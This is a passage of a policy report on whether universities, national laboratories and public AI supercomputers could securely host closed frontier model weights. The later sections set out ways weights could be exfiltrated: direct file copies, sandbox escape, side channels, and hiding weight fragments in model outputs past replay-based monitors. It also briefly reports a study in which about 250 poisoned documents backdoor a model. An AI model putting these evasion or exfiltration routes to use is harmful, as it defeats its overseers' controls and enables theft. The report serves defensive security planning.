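Operators can fairly say that the supercomputer overlay was never meant to be sufficient for frontier weights. Guo and colleagues call it a starting point that operators can customize, and give the example of a machine shared by separate organizations, which may need its own overlay. A center hosting weights could keep the 288 controls and add the SL5 draft's requirements for exfiltration limits, signed code and isolation. Since both documents use the same catalogue of controls, an assessor could check the combined list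 without learning a new system.

The reply is correct, but the same flexibility also lets operators relax controls. Two centers can both follow the overlay while one allows unreviewed programs and sessions of unlimited length and the other allows neither. A developer who knows only that a center meets SP 800-234 therefore knows little about how safe its weights would be there. The developer would need to see how the center had adapted each control, above all those on software, outgoing data and storage. Developers could mistake compliance for adequate protection, because Guo and colleagues give the protection of AI models as one reason to secure supercomputers. The overlay may be adequate for a university's own small models.

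Raising the minimum security standard for a whole machine would also be impractical. If a center banned unapproved software and closed the outside connection, most of its scientists would have to leave. Many would object even to much milder controls. So the stricter rules would have to apply only to a separate part of the facility.

In September 2025, government centers were beginning to test a similar arrangement in pilot projects. Lee describes a design in which users enter a less protected landing area and send their jobs to more protected compute nodes, where nobody can work interactively. The center strictly controls the encryption keys and can erase data by destroying its key.

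## Open science and resistance to stricter security

Even if a research computing center applies strict rules to only a separate part of its operations, the university has to pay for that part, staff it and persuade researchers to use it. Most universities are poorly set up for this. Academics build their careers on published results and often work with people at other institutions, so accounts, data and code regularly move between sites. Funders also tend to judge a shared machine by how many scientists use it and what they publish. Turning users away for security reasons makes a center look worse by that measure, and preventing a theft does not make it look better.

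### Who can give orders at a university

*Cybersecurity for Research* (LaSalle, Howell and Martinez, 2023), a draft report for NIST, describes universities as highly decentralized and concludes that the top-down approach to security used in many companies "does not translate well" there. A department may buy its own servers and hire its own administrator. The university's security officer can advise a professor to take an old server offline, but often can't require it.

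LaSalle and colleagues relied on interviews, written comments and direct contact with more than 20 research institutions, so their draft reports what insiders think but doesn't measure how common each problem is. Indiana University's list of the main findings includes low awareness of security among researchers and administrators, and a culture clash between them and security staff. Security teams can also be small. In 2020, one manager oversaw IT security for the whole University of Bath, whereas RAND's SL3 calls for at least two dozen people.

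A national laboratory's unclassified computing centers serve much the same outside scientists as university centers do, but their managers have more authority. Most of the people who run the machines work for one contractor, and the Energy Department can write security terms into the contract.

### The Science DMZ

Many universities already run a separate research network, which they built to bypass the campus firewall. Engineers at ESnet, the Energy Department's research network, call this design the Science DMZ. (A DMZ, or "demilitarized zone", is the part of a network between the internet and an organization's internal systems.) *The Science DMZ* (Dart, Rotman and colleagues, 2013) explains why scientists wanted this design.

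A campus firewall mostly handles small amounts of traffic from thousands of office computers. A large scientific transfer can arrive faster than the firewall can process it, and the firewall then drops some of the packets, the small pieces in which data travels. TCP, the protocol behind most scientific transfers, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down sharply. The upper limit on its speed is

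speed = (packet size / round-trip time) × 1 / √(loss rate)

In 2012 a faulty part in an ESnet router dropped one packet in 22,000. With 9-kilobyte packets and an 80-millisecond round trip, roughly the time between the American coasts, this loss would limit a 10-gigabit link to about 133 megabits per second. A two-terabyte file that should take 27 minutes to transfer would take 33 hours. Within a campus, where the round trip is perhaps one millisecond, the same loss would hardly matter.

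The Science DMZ therefore keeps firewalls out of the long-distance part of the path. Its data transfer nodes connect almost directly to the campus's edge router. In the basic design described in ESnet's *Science DMZ Architecture*, a transfer from outside crosses only two network devices. Data going to an office computer still passes through the campus firewall, but the firewall slows it only slightly over that short distance.

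The US National Science Foundation began funding campus Science DMZs in 2012 and had supported about 20 by 2013. AARNet's *What is Science DMZ* explains the same design to users of Australia's academic network.

The campus gives up the separate firewall on this path to gain speed. Instead, the router or switch uses access lists to allow or block a connection based on its addresses and the service it uses, without examining the content. In slides, ESnet (2019) presented the network's limited scope as an advantage because it "makes security policy exceptions easy".

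ESnet's *The Science DMZ Architecture and Security* defends the design as a way to separate risks and reduce complexity. That defense is fair, because the transfer nodes run only a few programs, with no email or document software for an intruder to exploit, and the office network keeps its firewall. The trade-off is probably worthwhile for data that scientists intend to publish anyway.

The Science DMZ is a bad design for protecting weights. An access list that admits partner institutions also admits an intruder who has taken over a partner's machine, which is how Stakkato moved between centers. The transfer nodes are built to move terabytes quickly and often connect directly to the center's main storage, so a host would have to keep the weights off any storage those nodes can read. Still, staff at a campus with a Science DMZ already know how to run a network with its own equipment and security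 policy alongside the ordinary one. A weight enclave needs the same kind of separation, but to restrict data transfers rather than speed them up.

### The case against hardening

Many academics object to restrictions on principle, and American policy has supported them since the Cold War. President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, when scientists feared that efforts to keep technology from rival states would restrict open research. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists normally publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Under the policy, the products of fundamental research would remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government would mainly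 use classification where national security required control.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole, but the policy has lasted. The Defense Department later restated it to the armed services in a memorandum, which the Association of American Universities reproduced in *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

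NSDD-189 gives opponents of a weight enclave limited support. Its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary products such as a company's unpublished weights, though the directive does protect what researchers discover about the model. A conflict would arise if the developer could veto a paper for revealing too much, because the project might then no longer count as fundamental research. A host could avoid most such conflicts by checking outgoing data for size and hidden content without restricting the researchers' conclusions.

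The practical objections are that stricter security keeps out researchers and slows work. A policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists calls current research security efforts costly and argues that they exclude talented researchers with connections abroad. It recommends that the government concentrate on risky technologies and on the private sector, where most sensitive technology originates. This is a good argument against stricter rules for a whole university but a weak one against an enclave for frontier weights, because the weights are a risky technology from the private sector.

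Strict rules also slow users down, and some will get around them. Most of the private SSH keys in the MIT study had no passphrase, which saved their owners only a few seconds of typing. A researcher who must wait a day for approval of each script has a much stronger motive to avoid the rules. She might export the model's activations in small batches and analyze them on an ordinary machine, or switch from the closed model to an open one.

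Universities have opposed even modest federal requirements. In 2023 the White House proposed holding their research to the 15 safeguards that contractors apply to ordinary federal contract information (EDUCAUSE Review, *Cautious Optimism on OSTP Research Cybersecurity Requirements*). These include identifying users, scanning for malware and fixing known flaws. EDUCAUSE, the association for university information technology, asked the government to replace them (EDUCAUSE, 2023), and the final guidelines left them out. EDUCAUSE had a reasonable case, since rules for contractors' office systems can fit a laboratory badly, and many universities already take most of these measures. Still, universities that resisted a mandate for 15 basic safeguards are unlikely to welcome several hundred controls.

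Hardly anyone has measured how much security delays academic research or how many collaborators researchers lose because of it. Newsroom America reported in September 2026 that Rice University had won federal money for the first national survey of research security, but the survey is meant to measure foreign influence.

### Where universities have accepted strict rules

Researchers do accept strict rules when they cannot get the data any other way. The Defense Department and other agencies share controlled unclassified information with some university projects, which must protect it under NIST SP 800-171. The Defense Department checks compliance through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program. CMMC Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds 24 more to defend against sophisticated attackers such as states.

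Applying 110 requirements to every office and laboratory would be impractical, so many universities keep the controlled data in a campus enclave with its own network, accounts and rules. Purdue University, for example, built a separate cluster called Weber for restricted research. Enclave users typically work through a remote desktop and cannot freely copy files out.

Campus enclaves work partly because central staff handle compliance, which few professors could manage alone. The staff also learn from one another, and Trusted CI's *Compliance Programs* lists several groups that share advice on these rules. It also lists a series of articles from NCSA, the Illinois center that helped trace Stakkato, about obtaining SOC 2 certification, which requires an independent audit of security controls.

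Researchers' views of the enclaves are less clear, because the public discussion comes largely from the people who run them. Most users had little choice but to use the enclaves, since the sponsor would not have released the data otherwise. A host for frontier weights would have similar leverage over anyone who wanted white-box access to a closed model.

A campus enclave would give a host a start on SL3, which includes SP 800-171 among many measures. It would not be enough, because users can normally read the controlled data they work with, while SL3 forbids anyone to read the weights file directly. Enclaves are also expensive to run.

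Medical research offers a closer model. Berkeley Lab's *Medical Science DMZ* adapts the Science DMZ to medical data by adding physical, administrative and technical safeguards, but it is still designed to move data quickly. Britain's OpenSAFELY service keeps the data where it is. Researchers write their programs using dummy records, the service runs them on real patients' records, and staff check the results before releasing them. The researchers never see an individual record. Many epidemiologists put up with this during the Covid-19 pandemic because it let them study tens of millions of people. Researchers who study AI models could similarly develop an experiment on an open model, then submit the code to run on the closed one.

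Some universities have moved classified research off campus. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department at an air force base in Lexington, with its own staff, budget and guards. Another MIT defense laboratory became the independent Draper Laboratory in 1973, after protests during the Vietnam War. An off-campus laboratory can set strict security rules without imposing them on students and faculty in Cambridge or needing their agreement. A campus enclave is less insulated from the rest of the university, because its users keep their offices there and the same administrators may run both the enclave and the ordinary machines.

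### Research security duties under NSPM-33

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which the first Trump administration issued in January 2021, was supposed to set a minimum security standard for all large American research institutions. *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (Prabhakar, 2024) applies it to those that averaged more than $50 million a year in federal research money over three years. Each must certify that it has a program covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, research security training and, where relevant, export control training. Federally funded research centers, which include Lincoln Laboratory and most of the Energy Department's laboratories, count as separate institutions.

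It has never been clear what the cybersecurity duty requires. A university's program must be "consistent with" the NIST report by LaSalle and colleagues within a year of the report's final publication, but the report offers resources and advice rather than requirements. EDUCAUSE's *Research Cybersecurity Effective Practices and NSPM-33* (2026) calls the 2024 guidance vague. In September 2025 COGR, an association of research institutions, still listed the cybersecurity standards as pending.

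The timetable is also uncertain. The law firm BakerHostetler expected deadlines from mid-2026 into 2027, depending on the funding agency, in its guide *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline*. It warned that inaccurate certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. But as of 25 November 2026, universities were still waiting for the final requirements, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *FDP/EDUCAUSE Research Cybersecurity Program Effective Practices* (2026).

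EDUCAUSE and the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of universities and agencies that works on grant rules, have drafted practices to fill the gap. Each university would write a plan covering who is responsible for security, how it manages risk in federally funded research, and how it might best adopt 14 controls chosen by the National Science Foundation. It would review the plan at least every three years, or after a serious incident. Lead researchers would attest that their teams understand their duties. The federal committee working on the requirements has included these practices in its recommendations, so they may become binding.

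The 14 controls would improve security at many universities, but they fall far short of what a center needs to host frontier weights. Even the supercomputer overlay, which has 288 controls, leaves a center at about SL2. A written plan for how a university might adopt the 14 controls is little evidence of whether a state could copy the weights.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) upholds NSPM-33 and lists cybersecurity guidelines for research institutions among its planned measures. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) found that it gives little detail on what the guidelines would contain. The strategy also calls for more counterintelligence support for research centers, which would probably help a center hosting frontier weights more than another written plan.

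National laboratories already have an Energy Department risk matrix that helps officials judge how sensitive an unclassified field is before they decide who gets access, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. A host could use the matrix to put frontier weights in a stricter category than climate data on the same site.

The government has acted much faster on universities' foreign partners than on the security of their computers. In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their foreign ties. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that their federal funding was at stake. By 19 October all 30 had cut ties with the foreign entities in question, according to Newsroom America. Universities can evidently change within two months when the order is specific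 and their funding depends on it. *Columbia reviews federal call to ‘safeguard’ research from ‘foreign interference’* (Zuloaga, 2026) describes a much less specific letter that the Education and State departments sent them in November, which asked for "heightened vigilance".

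## Security at NAIRR, Isambard-AI, the EuroHPC AI factories and the Genesis Mission

Governments have also been building or pooling computers for AI research. The American NAIRR, Britain's Isambard-AI, the European Union's AI factories and the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission are the four public programs where frontier weights are most likely to be placed outside a developer. No public document shows that any of these programs holds a developer's closed frontier weights or has approval to hold them. The OpenAI model at Los Alamos is on the classified Venado machine, under an agreement that predates the Genesis Mission.

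### NAIRR

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) shares computers that other organizations own. The US National Science Foundation has led a pilot since January 2024, in which federal agencies and companies contribute supercomputer time, cloud credits and software. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply by describing their project, and successful applicants get time on one of the contributed systems.

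The operator of each NAIRR system controls the accounts, separates users from one another and decides what data they may bring. Being part of NAIRR is therefore little evidence that a system is secure. The contributed systems have included university clusters and a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, and a developer would need to know which machine its weights were going to.

The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department lead NAIRR Secure, the pilot's track for research on sensitive data such as medical records. Oak Ridge had already built CITADEL, a framework that lets approved projects use protected health information on its open-science supercomputers. This is useful experience for a host, but health-data rules aim mainly to keep patients' records private, and a system can satisfy them and still be far below SL4.

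In August 2025 the National Science Foundation invited proposals for an operations center to take NAIRR beyond the pilot, offering up to $35 million over five years. The center would mainly coordinate the resource, so each machine's operator would still be responsible for protecting it.

### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI is a single machine, and its builders have published much of its security design. The University of Bristol's Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs it, and the British government paid the £225 million cost. It served about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the university's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Academics, start-ups, small firms and public bodies can apply. Once officials approve a project, software sets up its accounts, storage and permissions in seconds, as the university's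 *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* explains.

The machine could easily run a frontier model. It has 5,448 graphics processors, four per node, and a two-terabyte model would fit in the graphics memory of six nodes out of more than 1,300.

McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods wrote in *Isambard-AI* in April 2024 that security should protect against "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage", an ambitious goal for a university machine. Isambard-AI sits in prefabricated modules in a science-park car park. Site plans from November 2023 show a 4.2-meter fence, vehicle barriers and cameras.

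#### How a user gets in

Older supercomputers tend to trust anyone who is already inside the network. Isambard-AI follows "zero trust", an approach in which every user and service must prove that it is allowed to use each resource, wherever the request comes from. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works.

A researcher who wants an account must first have a place on an approved project. She then identifies herself through MyAccessID, a European service that sends her to her own university's login page, where the university checks her password and second factor. Under this arrangement, called federated identity, Bristol relies on her university to confirm who she is and does not have to issue another password. People whose employers are outside the federation use a separate login service.

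To open a command line, she requests an SSH certificate, a signed file that lets her log in for a limited time. She connects through a bastion, a relay that only passes SSH connections to the login nodes, which cannot be reached directly from the internet. From a login node, she submits jobs through Slurm, as on other supercomputers.

About 20 administrators have separate accounts, which they log in to with hardware keys. They reach the management network through a dedicated private connection and receive temporary privileges. No single role controls every part of the system.

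Isambard-AI has the zones that NIST recommends, plus one for security monitoring. The login services and the monitoring run in separate public-cloud accounts outside the supercomputer, so an intruder who takes over a compute node cannot simply delete the monitoring records. NCC Group, a commercial security company, watches for threats around the clock. The design also provides for a "kill switch" that can disconnect one suspicious user, or block everyone by shutting the bastions, without waiting for the Isambard team.

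#### What the design stops

The second factor and the short-lived certificates would stop intruders from using stolen logins to move from center to center, as Stakkato and the 2020 intruders did. Unlike a stolen SSH key, which works until somebody removes it, a certificate copied from a laptop soon expires.

The management zone accepts no direct connections from the other zones, which also makes it harder for an intruder on a login node to become an administrator of the whole machine. Staff can patch the bastions one at a time while the service keeps running. Isambard-AI also has someone monitoring it at night, which Bath's Balena did not.

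#### What it leaves

The design still depends on the security of the users' own institutions. MyAccessID draws on eduGAIN, a worldwide network of more than 8,000 login systems and services. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that eduGAIN gives supercomputing centers little control over how carefully each institution checks its users. A state that took over one university's login system could probably impersonate any researcher at that university who had a project in Bristol.

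Malware on a researcher's laptop could still use her open connection, and the certificate's expiry only limits how long that lasts. The service that signs certificates is also an attractive target, because anyone who controlled it could issue themselves a valid login.

Zero trust gives weights limited protection inside the machine. Users' programs run directly on the hardware because virtual machines would slow the largest jobs. The network hardware keeps different groups' traffic apart with labels that users cannot see or change, and no user program runs on the main storage servers. But a program with permission to load a model can still copy it. In 2024, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues described the separation between groups of users as "soft", with stronger isolation planned. That November, encryption across the whole system was unfinished and formal security certification was still to come.

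Isambard-AI controls who comes in much more strictly than what goes out. Its builders wanted users to be able to move large data sets to other national facilities and public clouds, which is the opposite of RAND's limits on outgoing data. The login system has features that fit SL3, but weights in an ordinary project would be protected only to about SL2, because the project's users could read the file directly. Hardware tampering and a dishonest administrator are also risks.

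#### What data it accepts, and on what terms

The British government classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* forbid any work above OFFICIAL, the lowest level. Users may bring OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material only if they apply suitable controls themselves, because the center will not do so automatically.

BriCS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security duties similarly. The center secures the buildings, hardware and network, while users secure their data and programs and watch for incidents affecting them. This arrangement is common in cloud computing, where customers often have security teams. But a user of Isambard-AI may be a doctoral student, who would be responsible for noticing the theft of any developer's weights she had a copy of.

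The university also limits most of its liability to £1,000, far less than a frontier model costs to train. Users must try to share their useful results with the public and may not use the machine commercially. The center does not back up users' data, which suits weights because a backup could become a forgotten second copy. A developer would want its own contract in any case.

The strongest evidence that people trust Isambard-AI with valuable material comes from medicine. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes how the company Prima Mente trained a 100-billion-parameter model there to study dementia, in a project that involves sensitive patient data. The model would take up about 200 gigabytes. It is a specialized model that its developer chose to build in Bristol, and it is a less obvious target than the most capable general models.

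#### The AI Security Institute's work

The UK's AI Security Institute uses Isambard-AI for research on the risks of advanced models. In one study, the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a model, almost regardless of the model's size.

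In another, the institute and Geodesic Research built open models from scratch to test whether stories about dangerous AI make a model behave worse. The stories did, and adding just 0.1% of artificial text about well-behaved AI strongly improved behavior.

Both projects needed control over training, which a finished commercial model would not have given them. Anthropic could therefore take part without sending Claude's weights to Bristol. The institute's use of Isambard-AI shows that a university center can support serious AI safety research, but it is not evidence that the government considers the machine safe for closed weights.

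### FRIDGE

Britain's health-data services partly address the problem of users copying what they can read by keeping records in trusted research environments (TREs), secure systems where approved researchers analyze data without taking it away. FRIDGE, a project the Alan Turing Institute led from February 2025 to March 2026, extends an existing TRE onto part of a supercomputer.

*FRIDGE* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes the setup in three steps. The supercomputer's staff cut off a group of computers from the internet and the rest of the machine. They hand control of that group to the organization that runs the trusted research environment (TRE), and the organization configures it under its own rules. The organization then opens an encrypted tunnel so that the two parts of the TRE can exchange data only with each other.

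The Alan Turing Institute divides the isolated computers into two networks with a strict firewall between them. The outer network receives requests from the home TRE, while the inner one holds the data and runs the jobs without administrator rights. The inner network cannot contact the internet, and the outer one may fetch software only from selected sources. If a malicious program escapes its container (the package that separates it from other programs) and takes over a node, it should have no way to send the data out.

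This is the closest thing to a weight enclave on any of the open machines in these programs. A developer could act as the TRE's operator, hold the encryption keys, choose the researchers and check every result before release. It could then use public hardware without giving the university day-to-day control of the weights.

FRIDGE was designed for patient data, though, and some of its design choices suit model weights poorly. Researchers can bring their own software in containers, but the SL5 draft would require that software to be tested and signed before it was allowed near the weights. Results must leave through the home TRE, but the people who check them normally look for details that could identify a patient. They would need different tools to find part of a model hidden in a table of activations. After a trial of partly automated checking, DARE UK (2026), the program that funded FRIDGE,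 reports that complex outputs still need manual review even in health research.

The host is a harder problem because, under the Alan Turing Institute's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the supercomputing center still runs the hardware, the network and the isolation itself. O'Reilly notes that the center's staff are legally barred from looking inside the TRE but could technically do so, and that FRIDGE may be insufficient for highly sensitive data. A state could exploit that access by recruiting a staff member or taking over an administrator's account.

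A follow-on project called TRUSTEE is evaluating confidential computing, which would also hide the data from the host. That would remove much of the need to trust the center's staff, although they could still carry out physical attacks that current chips do not stop.

FRIDGE now runs on both Isambard-AI and Dawn, an AI supercomputer in Cambridge. FRIDGE's successor, AIRR-BRIDGE, will bring in large health data sets, such as UK Biobank's records on 500,000 people, but it was not yet in regular service in July 2026.

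### The EuroHPC AI factories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking is an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with European governments, while national centers host and run them. A 2024 EU regulation added "AI factories" to its work. Each factory combines access to an AI supercomputer with data, training and technical help, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. EuroHPC had selected 19 by October 2025, some based on existing machines and others waiting for new ones.

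Companies can ask the EuroHPC AI factories for anything from a small trial to a large training run. Applicants generally must be based in an EU country or in one associated with the EU's research or digital programs, but this requirement does not involve vetting their staff. A hostile intelligence service could meet it by recruiting an employee of an eligible start-up.

EuroHPC has no single login or security design. Each hosting center handles daily operations, and the isolation it offers and the data it accepts can differ from site to site. LUMI, the EuroHPC machine in Finland, uses MyAccessID, so like Isambard-AI, it relies on other institutions to identify their users. The hosting center at Jülich, a victim of the 2020 attacks, now runs JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (a machine capable of a billion billion calculations per second).

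The regulation is more specific about suppliers. EuroHPC may restrict who can bid for a supercomputer to protect security or European "strategic autonomy", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Most universities lack this protection against supply-chain tampering. Even so, LUMI uses accelerators from AMD and JUPITER uses accelerators from NVIDIA, both American companies. Excluding a risky supplier also does not prove that the remaining hardware is free of tampering or stop a user from copying a file.

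An AI factory could probably build something like FRIDGE, since the software and documents are public. A developer would have to negotiate for an enclave with a particular center, because admission to EuroHPC does not include one.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order requires the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a single research platform, with companies and universities as partners. The department runs 17 national laboratories, so the program covers both open-science machines and laboratories that do classified work.

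The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission gives security more weight than the founding documents of most research computing programs do. The platform must follow the rules on classified information, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. The Department of Energy must vet and authorize outside users, and set strict, uniform standards for partners who use its data, models and computers. Those standards must cover export controls. Members of Congress have since written to the department about Chinese nationals' access.

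These provisions direct officials to write and enforce rules, and the protection depends on what those rules require. An open-science supercomputer does not gain the defenses of a classified one by joining the platform. The order also does not limit outgoing data or specify how to store a company's weights.

In December 2025 the Energy Department announced $320 million for the Genesis Mission, including money for a shared system called the American Science Cloud and for new scientific models. The same month, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed agreements to collaborate. These agreements don't show that the laboratories have received any model weights, because a company can let laboratory scientists use a model through its own service without transferring the weights.

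The order also set an August 2026 deadline for showing that the platform could work on at least one scientific problem. Meeting it would show that the platform's parts work together and produce useful science, but a developer would learn little about whether a state could steal a model from the platform.

The Genesis Mission's platform is built to help scientists share data and models among laboratories, which makes it harder to secure weights hosted there, because each new connection gives an intruder another possible route. If Congress passed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would also receive developers' weights for testing. The safest arrangement would be to keep the testing program separate from the platform, even though the platform would have the computers, staff and industry partners that the program needs.

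## Visiting researchers who run their own code near the weights

To study a model's internals, researchers insert their own code between the steps of its computation. The code might copy the activations at one layer, replace some of them to see how the answer changes, or adjust the weights themselves. It runs on the same processors as the model, with the weights in memory beside it. Accommodating this code is the hardest part of a host's security design, because guards, shielding and air gaps work by keeping outsiders away from the weights, and a visiting researcher's program has to run next to them.

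The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* settles the conflict in favor of security by banning interactive coding in weight enclaves. If testing and signing a program takes one working day, ten revisions of an analysis script take two weeks instead of an afternoon.

The problem is much the same at a university center and on the unclassified side of a national laboratory, where most users come from outside the laboratory. Staff at a classified center would know more about their users, but the center would still run those users' code.

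### How weights could get out

A dishonest visitor and an attacker using an honest visitor's stolen account pose the same technical problem, because the system receives the same commands from both. The simplest leak is a program that reads the weights file and copies it, which ordinary shared storage allows. Research software can also expose the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that NDIF, a research service, lets users work with a copy of a model's parameters. This stops one user from changing the model for everyone else, but the copy contains the same values. That is harmless for open models, but a host with a closed model would have to stop users from exporting the copy.

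A host can also confine each program to a sandbox, which limits the files and connections the program can use. Brandt, Morris and colleagues (2026) tested this for science gateways in *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp*. These gateways are websites that run a scientific program on a supercomputer for people who may not have an account there. The researchers used two Linux security features to make three astrophysics programs give up most of their access to files and networks before reading anything a user had sent. The researchers tried to gain administrator rights from inside the sandbox and failed.

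Flaws in the kernel can still defeat such a sandbox, because the kernel enforces it. Brandt and colleagues name two recent Linux flaws, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, that only a kernel update can fix. They add that many sandboxes fail in practice because of bad configuration. They know of no public case in which a gateway was an attacker's main way in, but gateway users only supply input to a fixed program. White-box researchers run their own code, which gives them much more freedom to look for a flaw.

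Accelerators may hold traces of one job when the next one starts, as the LeftoverLocals flaw showed. Clearing the memory between users reduces this risk, and giving the model its own accelerators means that only the people who study that model could find any traces left behind. Two programs that run at the same time are harder to separate, because one can signal to the other by making a shared component faster or slower. Sandbox designers have mostly left these timing signals out of their threat models because they are difficult to eliminate.

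MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues for tolerating very slow leaks. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take more than three years, and copying a two-terabyte model would take about a century. Some hardware channels are much faster, so a host would have to measure its own equipment before relying on this argument.

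An attacker who controls the server running a model can also hide pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense that fixes the random numbers used to generate each answer, so that a separate computer can replay the answer and check which words the model should have chosen. If the answer contains hidden data, some of its words will differ from those.

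Small hardware differences change a few words of a model's output, so an attacker can still hide a little data there. In tests on an open 30-billion-parameter model, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model on a server that sends out about a terabyte a day, this would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the remaining room for smuggling out data at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators running at full capacity could still leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A research host would be far smaller, and 100 accelerators with the same output per accelerator would take about 25 years to leak a two-terabyte model.

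Hidden messages in text are probably a minor risk for a research host. A more serious problem, which Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge, is that the replay method offers no defense when revealing the weights is the intended behavior. Replaying a visitor's program would only confirm that it produced the output it was written to produce. Even a good-faith experiment can disclose something about the weights, because activations and gradients depend on them.

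### Activations can take up more space than the model

Take a model with 120 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers for every token, stored at two bytes per number. One token's activations then take up

120 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 3,932,160 bytes, or about 3.9 MB

The activations for a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words of text, take up about 3.9 TB, almost twice the size of a two-terabyte model. A cap on outgoing data tight enough to protect the weights therefore also prevents researchers from exporting activations in bulk.

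Researchers often need much less than this. The table shows how long it would take to transfer some things they might want to take away at 1 megabit per second. A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a layer's activations, such as whether the model is answering a trick question. A feature dictionary is a second model that breaks a layer's activations into parts that are easier to interpret.

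| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| A probe for one layer | 33 KB | Under a second |
| One score for each of 10,000 prompts | 40 KB | Under a second |
| One layer's activations for a million tokens | 33 GB | 3 days |
| A dictionary of a million features for one layer | 66 GB | 6 days |
| One full gradient (a number for every weight) | 2 TB | 185 days |
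| All layers' activations for a million tokens | 3.9 TB | 364 days |

RAND's SL4 limit is stricter, at 5% of the file size per year, or 100 GB for this model. Under it, all the host's users together could export full activations for only about 25,000 tokens a year. A single feature dictionary would use two-thirds of the allowance, even though it is a finished research result rather than raw data.

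Storing the activations at lower precision, or keeping only a sample of them, would reduce these sizes considerably. But a thief can compress the weights too, so the host has to decide what visitors may run inside the enclave and what they may take out, rather than simply raising the cap to match.

### Fixed operations instead of free code

One option is to give researchers a fixed set of operations instead of letting them run arbitrary code. NDIF runs a version of this for open models, mainly on a supercomputer at NCSA in Illinois. A researcher writes code on her laptop, and the NNsight software converts it into a graph that lists the operations and where each one attaches to the model. The server receives the whole graph, runs it alongside the model's computation, and returns only the values she marked to save.

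This design also reduces the amount of data that has to leave the server. In activation patching, a researcher replaces some activations from one prompt with those from another to see which ones matter. NDIF can swap the activations and compare the results on the server, then return only how much the swap shifted the model from one answer toward another. An older system, Petals, has to send the activations to the researcher's computer and back.

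Companies' own researchers may work more freely. *NNsight and NDIF* describes Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Because of this, users can't safely share a running copy of the model, and each needs a separate one. A host that gave visiting researchers the same freedom would need more accelerators and would have to trust them more.

A graph gives the host the complete experiment before any of it runs, so software could automatically reject forbidden operations. But NNsight allows all 217 basic operations in PyTorch, which users can combine to edit weights or train new components. Banning users from saving the weights would not be enough, because some combinations of permitted operations could disclose weights indirectly. The host of a closed frontier model would have to allow far fewer options, perhaps a few dozen complete procedures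 such as "train a probe on this layer", each returning a result of limited size.

A short menu of approved methods would cover much routine safety testing. It would rule out studies of the weights themselves, such as searching them for recurring structures, and most work on new methods. The host could add a new method after reviewing it, but these reviews would most delay the people who invent methods, who are often the researchers a host most wants to attract.

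Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, recommend a similar arrangement, in which outside evaluators use some white-box tools through an interface and never receive the parameters. They think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain the risks of deeper access. But they are writing about evaluation, which repeats known tests more often than open-ended research does, so their conclusion may not fully apply to such research.

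### Checking results before release

A host could also handle activations the way OpenSAFELY handles patient records, and release only results that someone has checked. The researcher's approved script would run inside the enclave, and she would receive a probe, a table of scores or a chart.

A firm limit on the total volume of data that visitors can take out would provide most of the protection for the weights. If a host runs 100 projects a year and lets each take out 10 megabytes, the total is 1 gigabyte a year. Even if every visitor were a spy and the checkers missed everything, copying a two-terabyte model would take 2,000 years, and copying a compressed 200-gigabyte version would take 200. This holds only if the checked exit is the sole way out. A visitor who escaped the sandbox and found another connection could bypass the limit.

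The content still needs checking because some damaging secrets are tiny. A 32-byte encryption key could unlock an encrypted copy of the weights that a thief had already taken. A short list of prompts that defeat the model's safeguards would also fit under any size limit.

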